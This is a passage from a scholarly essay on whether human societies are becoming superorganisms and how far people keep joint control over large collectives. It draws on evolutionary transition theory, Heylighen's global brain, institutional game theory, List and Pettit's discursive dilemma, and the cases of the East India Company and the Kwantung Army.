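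The feedback Krall describes is plausible, and it explains why nobody had to plan the growth of farming societies. Her evidence that people cannot manage the result is weaker. She cites climate change and species extinction, which continue even though people know about them. This shows that joint control has been inadequate so far, but not whether people are unable to change the economy or disagree about whether and how to change it. The comparison with ants cannot settle that either, because ants have no laws or treaties through which to attempt joint control. Krall herself leaves open whether humans can intentionally undo what agriculture began.

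### McShea's four reasons for doubt

McShea compares human societies with the products of earlier transitions and doubts that they belong in the same category. He says he is sceptical, but is not arguing that no human transition has happened. He does not think it matters whether inheritance is genetic or cultural, so the argument from culture does not answer his objections.

McShea first argues that selection can act on a society only if the society is distinct, which requires its members to be well connected with one another and less well connected with outsiders. A cell easily meets this requirement, but most human groups do not, because nearly everyone belongs to several overlapping groups. He cites his own membership in a family, a tennis club, a university department and Costco. An army's chain of command is a different kind of hierarchy, because sergeants are not part of captains in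 the way that cells are part of organs.

The biologist Stephen Stearns suggested in 2007 that humans may have stalled partway through a transition to a higher-level individual. McShea cites him as saying this may have happened when group boundaries became fuzzy. Okasha thinks we should be cautious about that idea, since moderate cooperation may be stable in its own right rather than a stage in an unfinished transition.

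McShea also thinks selection acts too slowly on societies to turn a collection of people into an individual. An organism can succeed by persisting, growing or reproducing. An aspen that spreads quickly across a hillside, for example, replaces slower rivals even if none of them produces seed. But only reproduction makes many new variants at once and tests them against each other, and McShea credits it with producing organisms' complex adaptations. Societies occasionally split or found colonies, but most of them probably have no offspring and mainly persist and grow.

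These two reasons create a dilemma for anyone who expects a worldwide society to become an organism. Carmel concedes that a person can belong to several higher-level units at once, and he mentions the alternative of treating the whole global network of almost 8 billion people as a single unit. That would largely remove the problem of boundaries, because hardly anyone would be outside the network. But there is only one such network, with no rivals and no offspring, so it could adapt only by persisting and growing, not through selection among competitors. A global intelligence might still come about by design or through learning, but it would not have arisen the way animals did.

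McShea also finds the human division of labour unimpressive by biological standards, because it is mostly behavioural and reversible. Unlike a liver cell, which never becomes a nerve cell, a firefighter occasionally becomes a pianist. The most important kind of specialisation is in reproduction. Coral colonies have no specialised reproducers and almost no other division of labour, while bryozoans, another group of colonial sea animals, have both. Human reproduction isn't confined to a specialised few, since nearly any small group chosen at random would include some women and could found a new society. McShea allows that flexible roles may work better than fixed ones, but argues that they don't fit the earlier pattern.

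Finally, there is little evidence of a complexity drain in people. Human brains have probably shrunk somewhat over the past few thousand years, and some researchers think humans have domesticated themselves and might have lost some brain structures as a result. McShea considers none of this conclusive and says there have surely been gains as well. He adds that people are physically able to survive alone in the wild, which none of their cells can do as far as we know.

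That observation is compatible with Carmel's claim that people have been almost inseparable from society since the first cities, although the two seem to conflict. McShea is describing what a human body can do, and Carmel is describing whether people who leave know enough to build a self-sufficient society. Someone can be physically capable of surviving in a forest without knowing how. A person can learn to farm or hunt, while a skin cell cannot grow back the parts its ancestors lost. People still depend heavily on society, as Haff's point about food shows, but not for the same reason that a cell depends on the body.

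McShea admits that his judgements are mostly impressionistic. He proposes measurements that could replace them, such as mapping who interacts with whom and comparing the result with the interactions between cells in a body. Until someone takes those measurements, he leaves two possibilities open. Either humans have not gone far towards becoming parts of a social individual and probably will not, or they have gone far by a very different route from earlier transitions.

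### Whether a society must reproduce

Carmel, writing in the same journal issue as McShea, argues instead that a cultural transition does not need reproductive specialisation. He agrees that societies of a billion people still lack it, although in biological transitions it came first, in groups of only hundreds. Following the biologist Eva Jablonka, he points out that a genetic change spreads because some organisms die out and others reproduce more, whereas a society can become more complex just because its members change their behaviour. Information can also pass between unrelated people, which is faster than genetic inheritance but less accurate.

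This answers the objection that humans have no equivalent of worker ants, but it doesn't explain what makes a society a unit of selection if it rarely reproduces. Carmel's explanation is inseparability. Once people depend completely on their society, their fate is tied to its fate, so selection on individuals weakens and selection on societies strengthens.

In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) rejects that step. He argues that a society does not become something that reproduces just because its members cannot live without one another. For example, the doctor, engineers and shopkeepers in a remote mining town may all depend on each other, yet the town may never found another one. On his account, an evolutionary transition produces a population of wholes that make more wholes like themselves, because only then can selection favour some over others. Societies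 in general do not form such a population. He considers this the most serious of McShea's objections.

It also counts against the broader theory that competition between groups explains much of human cooperation, on which arguments for a human transition often rely. Nejad Kourki draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who thinks such competition played some part but probably a minor one. Forager communities had few neighbours to compete with. They also lasted so long that selection among them would have been slow, yet people adapted to new conditions quite quickly. It is also unclear which groups were competing. Foragers lived in small bands, but families moved between them so often that the bands differed little, and the larger groups who shared a language seldom acted together.

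Defenders could reply that this definition is too narrow, and that a society might become a cohesive whole in some looser way. Nejad Kourki answers that reproduction gives the theory its explanatory power, because it accounts for how the whole accumulates adaptations. Without the reproduction requirement, biologists could not distinguish a new kind of individual from an unusually complicated institution. He would still call some changes in human history major transitions in a broader sense, but suggests explaining them with purpose-made tools, such as models of how people's interests come to align.

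His argument seems right, but its scope is limited. If societies do not reproduce, we have no reason to assume that the rest of the biological pattern will follow, including the loss of abilities in the parts. Societies may still be becoming more cohesive or more controlling, since neither change requires reproduction. Nobody has yet collected the data that would settle how often societies produce successors. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), the introduction to the journal issue, describes the whole field as still largely speculative.

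Nejad Kourki also disputes the link between complexity and control. He cites David Graeber and David Wengrow, who argue that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, organised complex societies with much less control from above than later states had. Carmel, however, thinks the rise of the Mesopotamian city-states probably marked a shift from egalitarian to coercive societies. If Graeber and Wengrow are right about even a few of these cities, complexity allows central control but does not require it.

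Nejad Kourki also worries that a belief in inevitable control could be self-fulfilling. If people think they must lose autonomy as society becomes more complex, they may stop defending it, and those in power can use the theory as an excuse. He acknowledges that this doesn't make Carmel's prediction false, and asks only that anyone who claims to have confirmed it meet a high standard of evidence.

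### Whether the parts of a higher-level individual must lose control

Even if Carmel is right that society is becoming a higher-level individual, it wouldn't follow that people are losing control over it. When free-living cells formed the first animals, they gave up much of their control over their own movement and division, but they could not set goals for anything larger either before or afterwards. The comparison with cells is therefore a reason to worry about people's autonomy, meaning their control over their own lives, but we can infer much less from it about their power over the collective.

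Autonomy and joint control can move in opposite directions. When voters support a law that makes everyone wear a seat belt, each driver loses a freedom, but the voters have exercised joint control. Carmel's prediction of rising control over members would come true if regulations multiplied, whether people kept voting for them or officials whom nobody could remove imposed them. The number of regulations would be the same in both cases, but in the second it would have grown because people had lost joint control.

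The difference is clearest in how a group suppresses conflict. In a *Volvox* colony, common descent and genetic limits on growth prevent most conflict, and no cell chose them. Davison and Michod count laws, norms and punishments as the human counterparts. People write these rules, argue about them and sometimes repeal them. Simon Powers and colleagues, who also believe in a human transition, consider such institutions central to it. The members of a higher-level individual held together in this way could have considerable joint control, though any one of them might have very little.

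If selection on societies simplified people's minds, as selection on bodies simplified cells, people might have less access to the collective intelligence. The evidence for such simplification is weak. Specialisation is a better-supported reason why people lack access. A forager could master most of what the band knew, but nobody today could learn more than a small part of what several thousand occupations require. But specialisation would limit access whether or not society was an individual in the biological sense.

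People can also lose control of a collective that nobody would call an organism. In a bank run, savers who would all prefer the bank to survive can destroy it because each tries to withdraw their money before the others do. Krall describes an economy that escapes people's control through similar feedback, and her account does not depend on the economy reproducing or being alive. So even if McShea and Nejad Kourki are right that society is not becoming a new organism, people may still be unable to control it.

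## The view that a global network makes individuals freer

Heylighen, like Carmel, compares society to a living organism, but he expects its members to become freer as the likeness grows. *The Global Superorganism* (Heylighen, 2007) gives the fullest version of his model, which does not require a society to reproduce to count as alive. He uses the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's definition of a living system as one that keeps producing its own components, which they called autopoiesis, or self-production. He points out that a childless aunt is still alive, and that a society whose people and machines keep producing more people and machines also meets the definition. Strictly, he thinks only global society meets it, because every smaller society imports some of what it needs.

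This answers the objection that a society without offspring cannot be alive. But Nejad Kourki asked how such a society could become well adapted. Heylighen argues that its parts adapt to each other. A supplier whose customers can go elsewhere must improve or close, and its own suppliers face the same pressure, so the network becomes more efficient even though selection does not act on it as a whole.

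### A nervous system without a centre

Heylighen takes the idea of a metasystem transition from Turchin. In such a transition, a new level of control and organisation emerges from previously separate systems, as when single cells formed the first animals. He thinks specialisation and dependence on others drive this transition in society by reinforcing each other. People who specialise come to depend on others for everything else, and once they can rely on those others, they can specialise further.

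Heylighen expects the transition to produce a global brain. *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society* (Heylighen and Lenartowicz, 2017) defines this as the distributed intelligence that emerges from all people and machines interacting over the internet. In the 2007 model, reporters and scientists act as the senses; libraries hold the memory; governments, markets and voters make decisions; and executives carry them out. No person or machine contains the intelligence of the whole. Heylighen thinks people find this strange because they imagine a little controller inside their own heads, whereas a brain is a network of neurons with nobody in charge.

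He and his colleague Johan Bollen also proposed a way for the web to learn. In a brain, the connection between two neurons becomes stronger when one fires soon after the other. Heylighen and Bollen applied the same rule to web pages. If many readers open page B shortly after page A, the link between them becomes stronger, and links that people rarely follow become weaker. A program can then start from several ideas and follow the strongest links outwards. In their prototype, starting from "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office". Readers would train such a system without meaning to, and each would change it very slightly.

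### Falling friction and flatter hierarchies

Heylighen argues that control will spread out as technology reduces friction, meaning anything that slows the movement of goods, money and information or wastes effort. Economists such as Oliver Williamson explain large organisations partly by the cost of doing business with outsiders. A firm has to find them, compare them, negotiate and learn whether to trust them, so it often hires staff instead. As technology lowers these costs, organisations can hand more of their work to independent specialists.

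Heylighen's example is a hospital that contracts out its cleaning. The managers know little about cleaning and, by Ashby's law, could not match the variety of everything their departments do. They only need to specify which rooms should be clean, and to what standard. He calls this functional autonomy, because the cleaners decide how to meet the standard. He adds a law from the cyberneticist Arvid Aulin that a system needs fewer levels of supervision when its parts are better at controlling their own work. If communication and skills keep improving, hierarchies should flatten. Some should turn into networks of equals, like a cleaning firm that serves many hospitals without being subordinate to any of them.

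The example works better for organisations than for people. The hospital no longer manages the cleaners, but the cleaning firm does, and an individual cleaner may have as many bosses as before. Even between the organisations, the hospital can still dictate most of the terms if it can easily find another firm and the firm cannot easily find another hospital.

Lower friction also has effects that Heylighen considers dangerous. He compares events to a row of billiard balls, each hitting the next until friction stops the motion. With less friction the chain is longer, so a poor harvest in one country can affect production in a second, share prices in a third and jobs in a fourth. One person's action may therefore reach further, but the person will find it harder to predict where its effects will end, so they may not gain more control. Computer viruses and stock market panics spread more easily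 for the same reason. Heylighen expects global institutions to become more important in containing such dangers, so even in his model some control becomes more centralized.

### An article improved by strangers

People can also coordinate without giving each other orders or even communicating directly. In their conversation *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (2021), Heylighen and the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson discuss stigmergy, in which one agent leaves a trace in a shared environment and the trace prompts others to act. Termites, for example, build a mound without any of them having a plan for it. They drop scented mud, and the scent attracts more termites, which add their mud where the pile is already highest.

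Heylighen thinks Wikipedia works in the same way, except that people can correct a trace as well as add to it. Suppose someone writes a three-sentence article about a railway bridge and says the bridge opened in 1887. A local historian changes the year to 1878. Another reader, who knows nothing about the bridge, notices that the date has no source and adds a tag asking for one. An engineer sees the tag, cites an old inspection report and writes a paragraph about the repairs it describes. The four have never met, and nobody gave them tasks. Each responded to the state of the page, and the result is better than any of them would have produced alone.

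The person who started the article had a little more influence than the other three because he or she chose the subject. None of the four controlled the medium. The article could improve because the software keeps old versions, which makes mistakes easy to undo, and because the site lets strangers edit. Anyone who could change those arrangements would have more power over the article than its contributors. On a commercial platform, unlike on Wikipedia, the owner usually makes the rules and decides which traces people see first. Researchers have studied the influence of that ordering by rearranging social media feeds.

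### The case for freedom and diversity

Heylighen knows that talk of a superorganism reminds people of Hitler, Stalin and the Borg, the collective of cyborgs in *Star Trek*. He replies that such systems are inefficient. He argues from Ashby's law that a network benefits when its members develop freely and disagree, because it then has more responses to draw on. Even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants leave the established trails. Following Turchin, he blames the Soviet economy's failure on a lack of feedback, since planners issued commands with little regard for their effects.

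The same trends that build the superorganism should also give people more options. The division of labour creates more occupations to choose from, lower friction makes it easier to travel, publish and buy things, and greater autonomy means fewer people need supervision. A connected society imposes common rules, but Heylighen compares them to traffic laws. Drivers give up the choice of which side of the road to use, and in return they can drive almost anywhere safely. He expects the new constraints to fall mainly on dictators and dominant organisations, because everyone will depend on so many others that no single person or organisation can dominate.

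*The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (Heylighen, 2002) cites the 1997 book *Collective Intelligence* by the French philosopher Pierre Lévy. Lévy goes further and claims that collective intelligence exists to enrich individuals. This is a claim about what a network is for, so examples of networks that exploit their members would not refute it. It does provide a test that Heylighen's argument from efficiency lacks, because a network could solve problems extremely well and still fail Lévy's test if its members were worse off.

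The argument from efficiency persuasively explains why societies benefit from freedom, but an inefficient system can last a long time, as the Soviet Union did for about seventy years. Competition from better systems is usually what removes it. Heylighen expects a single global network to win out, because any bloc that fell behind would have to open up to its more successful rival. No rival would then remain to outcompete the network if it treated its members badly.

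### Choosing a part and steering the whole

Functional autonomy gives people some control over how they do their work. Heylighen writes that organisations will become more autonomous in this respect while depending more on society to determine which functions are in demand. For example, a translator may be free to choose her hours, clients and methods, yet have no influence over whether people still want human translators. This autonomy gives her more control over her own life but no more control over the collective.

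One of Heylighen's own examples, from 2002, shows that whoever can adjust prices in a network would have more power than the individuals using it. He imagines a transport network that collects every traveller's destination and sends vans and buses to match. Each traveller's software agent negotiates a route to suit their budget and preferences. The government adds taxes and subsidies to the calculation, so a train might be the cheapest option because it pollutes less. Everyone can still choose freely among the routes on offer, but whoever sets the taxes and subsidies can move thousands of people from buses to trains. A company running the network could do the same for its own reasons.

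Heylighen's *The Global Brain FAQ* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2000) states that no person, organisation or computer controls the global brain, but also that all the people in it do. These statements are compatible if he means that people control it jointly rather than individually. As evidence that people control it, he says that it would cease to exist if they stopped using it, and that it responds to their wishes as a market responds to demand.

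Neither point establishes much joint control. People could switch the network off only by leaving together, and the same FAQ predicts that those who stay out will fall so far behind that they have to join. Demand also differs from a joint decision. Commuters who would all prefer clean air may each drive to work, because one car makes hardly any difference. Heylighen accepts that markets produce unwanted pollution and inequality, and he proposes a supranational body representing all users to change the network's rules when necessary. That would give people joint control through an institution, not through the network itself.

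### Access through closer interfaces

Heylighen expects access to improve as the barrier between a person's brain and the network shrinks. In 2007 he predicted small computers in clothing, glasses that lay information over the wearer's surroundings and, eventually, direct links to the brain. Someone might only have to think it was time to go home, and a software agent would find the quickest and cheapest cab, direct it to them and pay the fare.

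The passenger in this example has access to a service but learns almost nothing about how the network chose the cab. Faster interfaces mainly help with retrieval, and less with understanding. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, the network's conclusions will in practice be too complex for one person to comprehend. A person could ask for the reasons behind a particular recommendation, but the network would have to simplify them because the full list would be too long to grasp. Heylighen isn't worried by this, since nobody fully understands society today and most people are fairly satisfied with life in it. But a person who relies on a simplified explanation also has to trust the network that simplified it.

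### What became of the decentralisation forecast

In 2002, Heylighen predicted that governments and corporations would have less power to censor people or impose rules on internet users. He also expected each user's profile of preferences to stay on their own computer. The FAQ had described a huge central database of browsing behaviour, like those search engines already kept, as probably only a short-term solution because it fitted poorly with a distributed network. In 2007, he guessed that most of the developments he described would take place within 10 to 20 years, or by 2027 at the latest.

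Central databases have proved far more durable than Heylighen expected, and large companies hold detailed profiles of their users. Ownership of the physical network also became more concentrated. In *Wiring the global brain*, Peters (2019) argues that Heylighen's account is incomplete because it omits who owns the infrastructure. He quotes a blog post from the same year which reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had close to 65 percent of the cloud data storage market. The number of undersea cables partly owned by Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Amazon had risen eightfold in five years, and these companies used more than half of all international bandwidth. The figures are second-hand and seven years old, but they describe the opposite of what Heylighen forecast.

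Peters uses the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's division of a communication system into content, code and physical infrastructure. Any of the three can be free while someone controls the others. This helps explain why the forecast can seem right to users and wrong to critics. Far more people can publish than in 1990, so control over content has in one sense spread out, but a few companies own much of the infrastructure that carries and stores it.

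Heylighen's model contained reasons to expect this. He acknowledged that global competition could produce monopolies in some sectors, such as computer operating systems. He also argued that the world would converge on common rules because people tend to adopt whichever standard they encounter most often, which strengthens its lead until the alternatives disappear. But when a company owns the winning standard, this process gives the company power over everyone who uses the standard.

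Hierarchies inside organisations may still have flattened, which was a separate part of the forecast. A company with few layers of management can still own a large share of the world's cables. But a person's ability to influence the network depends less on the number of layers than on whether the people at the top have to listen.

### Later revisions

In their 2021 conversation, Wilson challenges Heylighen's assumption that parts which adapt to each other will form a whole that works well. He says some primate groups are stable even though the strongest members bully the rest. He thinks the market's invisible hand works only within systems that selection has already shaped as wholes. Heylighen agrees that improving each part separately does not generally produce the best whole, but replies that large systems are usually too complex for anyone to optimise directly, so most order has to come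 from local adaptation.

By the end he says he does not really believe in laissez-faire, and that societies often need some direction from above, as long as those in charge treat their policies as experiments. To raise Covid vaccination rates, for example, a government could require vaccination for some jobs, give vaccinated people privileges or make the vaccine easier to get, and see what works. This is partly a change of emphasis, since in 2007 he had already given governments a role in correcting markets.

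Heylighen also revised his expectation that global communication would help people resolve their differences and reach consensus. In *Collective Consciousness Supported by the Web* (2021), he and his colleague Shima Beigi warn that ideas circulating on the web may settle into a stable pattern that resists new information. If that happens, people who are free to post whatever they like may still be unable to change the network's collective beliefs.

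Other writers who use similar models have also become more concerned with control. *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) treats governance as a distinct challenge and leaves distributed governance to future research. In her published lectures, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) agrees that many people are becoming nodes in a global brain, but fears that AI services owned by different companies could combine into opaque systems that existing methods can't control.

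Heylighen's strongest reason for giving some power to governments, already in his 2007 paper, is that voters can replace a government that works badly, but nobody can replace the global market.

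## The view that institutions keep collective agents under human control

According to the last of the four views, the rules of institutions such as elections let people jointly control even very large collectives. In *How institutions shaped the last major evolutionary transition to large-scale human societies*, Powers, van Schaik and Lehmann (2016) also claim that the ability to negotiate rules was a key reason why societies became large.

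### How rules make cooperation worthwhile

Powers and colleagues describe an institution as a pair of games. In the political game, members of a group bargain over rules. In the economic game, they farm, trade or share food under those rules, and gain or lose by it. Hunter-gatherers play the political game when they discuss around the fire after sunset who should get which part of a kill. They play the economic game when they divide the next kill. People play the economic game all the time, but may change its rules only once in several generations. The rules for changing the rules, such as a constitution, usually last longer still.

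The argument relies on the folk theorem, a result in game theory. According to this theorem, self-interested people can keep cooperating if they expect to keep dealing with others, care about the future and cannot completely hide what they do. This can work in a group of any size, even if no two members meet twice, as long as each person's next partner learns how they behaved.

Suppose an honest deal earns a merchant 2 coins and cheating earns him 10. If nobody hears about it, he gains 8 coins by cheating. In medieval Europe, a system called the Law Merchant spread news of cheating. Traders could pay to register a complaint with a judge or to check a partner's record before a deal. If the judge fined our merchant 15 coins, he could refuse to pay, and nobody could force him. But if he expected 20 more deals at 2 coins each, his good name was worth 40 coins, so he would pay. He would end up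 7 coins worse off than if he had been honest.

Institutions also help create the conditions that the folk theorem requires. Between 1200 and 1800, most villages that shared farmland in one part of the Italian Alps let people buy or sell rights to it only if a majority of the other villagers agreed. This tied families to the village and gave them a reason to care about its future. Groups that share water or grazing land often appoint monitors and hold assemblies to exchange information. Some let a member who catches a cheat keep part of the fine, so enforcement doesn't depend on selflessness. In the *huertas*, the irrigated farmlands of Spain, assemblies of irrigators have set their own water shares, maintenance duties and penalties for a thousand years.

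In experiments that Powers and colleagues cite, groups that could talk, agree on a strategy and choose their own penalties came close to the best possible result. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people into cooperative and non-cooperative groups by how much they had contributed to a common pot. Under fixed rules with high punishments, both kinds of group generally contributed a lot. But when members had to develop the rules by voting, the non-cooperative groups failed to reach high cooperation. This was a harsh test, since most real groups contain both kinds of people, but it suggests that a group needs some willingness to cooperate before it can write rules that produce more cooperation.

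How much joint control people have also depends on where rules come from. Powers and colleagues think people mostly change rules from within, by negotiating. A rival theory, cultural group selection, holds that rules spread mainly because groups with better rules outcompete the others. If that theory fully explained the rules people live under, they would mostly inherit the winners' rules and choose few of their own. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* considers the evidence for the kinds of social learning the theory relies on far from conclusive, and explores negotiated institutions as an alternative. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* gives both processes a large role. For instance, competition helps determine which corporations and churches survive, while governments deliberately designed the United Nations climate convention.

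### Institutions for people who evolved in tribes

Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who favour cultural group selection, are less confident that institutions fit the people inside them. They describe human society as a "crude superorganism" in the subtitle of their article *Complex Societies* (1999). They think people have two sets of social instincts. One set, shared with other primates, makes us loyal to relatives and friends. The other evolved in tribes of a few hundred to a few thousand people, and makes us loyal to our own group, ready to punish those who break its norms and resentful of anyone who gives orders. States arose only about 5,000 years ago, and Richerson and Boyd see no reliable evidence that new instincts have evolved to suit them.

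Large societies therefore depend on "work-arounds" that make life in a huge organisation feel more like life in a tribe. In a chain of command, each leader deals mainly with a few near-equals, as the head of a band would. A regimental badge gives thousands of strangers a common identity. Courts and councils that seem tolerably fair make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. Force is also necessary but not enough, because the people who use it must cooperate with one another, and those they subdue seldom put up with it for long.

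Richerson and Boyd test the idea on the armies of the Second World War. The military historian Trevor Dupuy compared battles, adjusting as well as he could for equipment, surprise and position, and estimated that 100 German soldiers were as effective as about 120 American or British soldiers. Richerson and Boyd attribute much of the difference to small-group loyalty. German recruits trained together, travelled to the front together and served with men from their own region under officers who ate with them. The American army often sent replacements to the front alone, to join units of strangers.

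This evidence is suggestive but weak as a test. Dupuy's figure is what remained after he accounted for everything he could measure, so unmeasured differences between the armies may explain part of it. Even if Richerson and Boyd are right, the case shows that institutions can produce cooperation without giving members any joint control, and an institution that suits people's instincts may make them easier to exploit. German soldiers fought hard for a regime whose goals they had no lawful way to change, and the officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 failed.

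Followers could control their leaders more easily in smaller societies. Among the Blackfoot, bison hunters of the North American plains, a chief could guide a discussion but not dictate its result. If his decisions turned out badly, people began to listen to someone else, and a dissatisfied family could join another band. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers collectively dominate the leader.

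Powers and colleagues explain how farming weakened this kind of control. Stored grain let some families accumulate wealth and use it to gain support. Irrigated fields gave people more to lose by leaving. A leader could then influence the political game, for example by deciding how much of the harvest to keep. The same ties that made Alpine villagers care about the future would have made it harder for early farmers to escape a despot. Rules that restrict exit can therefore strengthen cooperation while weakening members' control over their leaders.

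Group size also matters, because larger groups take longer to agree. *Playing the political game* presents a model in which time spent reaching consensus is a disadvantage to each member, and people's influence over one another evolves. Depending on the conditions, the groups become either egalitarian or hierarchical. Some concentration of power may therefore arise without anyone seizing it, because members would rather spend their time on something else.

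### How a group forms a judgement

A group agent, such as a court, company or political party, must have judgements and goals and act on them fairly consistently, whereas a crowd can follow rules without having any views of its own. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows that this consistency is hard to achieve even if every member is perfectly rational.

One of their examples is a three-judge court. Under the law, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q). The judges vote as follows.

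| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p and q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. Most of the judges think the contract was valid, and most think there was a breach, yet most also think the defendant isn't liable. This happens because only Judge 1 belongs to both the majority on validity and the majority on breach. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

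If the court votes separately on the contract and the breach and then draws the conclusion, the defendant loses, although two of the three judges think he should win. If it votes only on liability, he wins, but the court can't justify the verdict by what most judges think about each issue. A group that wants to give consistent reasons may therefore have to hold a judgement that most members reject.

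A group may even have to hold a view that all its members reject. In another of their examples, three employees who own a company decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay. The first employee doubts that the device would work, the second that the danger is serious, and the third that the loss is bearable. All three therefore oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each condition, so if they vote on the conditions separately, the company buys the device.

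Groups also face this problem when they make related decisions at different times. Suppose a party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes have largely settled the question, whatever most members now think, unless the party is willing to borrow or to reopen those votes.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

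One might hope that another voting rule would avoid the dilemma. List and Pettit prove that no rule can, if it has to meet three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference who holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgement on each proposition depends only on what members think of that proposition, in the same way for all of them.

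The group must also accept either a proposition or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from its other judgements (deductive closure). The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who must judge p, q, "p and q" and its negation.

The three judges show why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". Anonymity and systematicity together require the court to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because p and q together imply "p and q". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", since it has rejected the negation. But "p and q" implies p, which it has also rejected. The argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so changing the number of votes needed wouldn't help.

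A group can avoid this result only by giving up at least one of the conditions. It might give up universal domain and rely on members' views following a particular pattern. If an odd number of members can stand in a single line so that, on every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it, majority voting is consistent because the group's judgements match those of the middle member.

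A group might give up completeness and accept only what a large majority supports. With k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, consistency is guaranteed only if more than (k − 1)/k of the members agree. Our court has three propositions, so it needs more than two-thirds, which means all three judges. It would then reach no view on the contract, the breach or liability. List and Pettit think that most groups that worked this way would get nothing done.

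The other two options are more practical. A group can give up systematicity, for instance by voting only on the premises, or it can give up anonymity and let one person or a board decide. Either choice affects how much power an individual has.

### What one member can control

A group that appoints one person to make all its judgements will be as consistent as that person. List and Pettit think a more realistic arrangement would give someone authority only when members' votes conflict, with a right of appeal to a court. They see something similar in companies, where directors are responsible for keeping decisions coherent. The directors have a lot of power, but shareholders gave it to them and can revolt to take it back.

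The person in the middle of the line has less power than it seems. The group adopts all of this person's views, but only because of where everyone else stands. If they changed their mind, someone else might be in the middle. By the standard of Chin and colleagues, they are lucky rather than in control.

Whoever chooses the procedure may have more power than either. In the court, a presiding judge who chose whether to vote on the premises or on the conclusion would decide the case without changing anyone's mind. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about what should count as a premise, so there may be no neutral way to choose. A member who understands this can sometimes get the result they want by arguing for a particular procedure.

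Most of the tools for controlling a group agent work only if several people use them. A constitution limits what leaders may do, but it needs people who will refuse to obey an unlawful order. Elections and shareholder votes can remove leaders, but a single vote rarely decides the outcome. Dissolving an organisation usually takes a legislature, a court or most of its members.

Courts give an individual more power, because one person can bring a case and a judge can order a government to stop what it is doing. But that person depends on the judge to agree and on officials to obey. A veto comes closest to individual control. When decisions must be unanimous, any member can stop the group from acting, but no member can make it act. Where the rules allow it, members can also leave without anyone's consent, but this affects the group only if enough people leave or if those who leave are hard to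 replace.

Control may also make a group less capable. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) treats organisations as past attempts to control something that outperforms individuals, and leaves open whether controlling a group always means limiting how well it can think. Some controls restrict a group more than others. If everyone has a veto, the group can seldom decide anything. An election every few years interferes much less with its daily work, but leaves more time for things to go wrong between votes.

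### A company and an army

The English East India Company received its royal charter in 1600 as a trading business. By 1765 it had an army and the right to collect taxes in Bengal, where millions of people had become its subjects, and the British government had little say in how it ruled them. In 1772 it ran short of money and asked the government for a loan, which gave Parliament the opportunity to impose conditions. The Regulating Act of 1773 set up a supreme court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about India. It also created a governor-general, who had to govern with a council of four and had an extra vote only to break ties. Three of the four regularly outvoted the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, until one of them died in 1776.

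Pitt's India Act of 1784 went further and created a Board of Control in London, whose orders on government, war and taxes the company had to obey. The company also needed Parliament to renew its charter, and Parliament used the renewals to take away more of its powers. The company lost its monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and had to stop trading altogether after 1833. In 1858, after a major rebellion, the Crown took over the company's territory and army. Parliament dissolved what was left of the company in 1874.

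Parliament did bring the company back under control, but this took at least 85 years, counting from the first act to the transfer of power. The 1784 act condemned conquest, yet the company's territory continued to grow, partly because letters took months to reach India and ministers often heard of a war long after it had started. Few people in Britain could vote for Parliament in 1784, and the people of India had no vote at any stage. So some people can jointly control a collective while those it affects most have no control over it.

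Institutions failed to control the Kwantung Army, a Japanese force that guarded a railway in southern Manchuria. In September 1931, some of its officers blew up a section of the track near Mukden, blamed Chinese soldiers and used the explosion as an excuse to occupy the region. The cabinet in Tokyo announced that it did not want the conflict to spread, but the army kept advancing. Japanese troops in Korea crossed the border to help without the emperor's permission, and the cabinet afterwards agreed to pay for them. The cabinet resigned in December. In May 1932, naval officers murdered the next prime minister, and no party leader headed a government again until after the Second World War.

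Outside pressure also failed. A League of Nations commission rejected Japan's claim of self-defence in 1932, and Japan announced the following year that it would leave the League. Leaving a collective can protect members from it, but in this case it let a state avoid the judgement of a larger collective. Japan's armed forces came under outside control only in 1945, when the Allies defeated Japan and dissolved them.

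Japan had a constitution, a parliament and elections, but Article 11 of its 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. In practice, the chiefs of staff reported directly to him, and the cabinet could not give them orders. The British Parliament, by contrast, had clear legal authority over the East India Company, and a good opportunity to use it when the company needed money.

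But the legal rules explain only part of the outcome. Japan's cabinet could have refused to pay for the troops from Korea and chose not to. Ministers had reason to fear assassination, and much of the press and public supported the army. That support also makes the case a less clear failure of joint control, since many Japanese people may have approved of the occupation. The cabinet, however, lost the ability to make any other choice. Two cases cannot establish how often institutions succeed, but these two suggest that controlling an organisation takes both a legal right to command it and people willing to use that right when doing so is dangerous or unpopular.

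### Whether the controllers are under control

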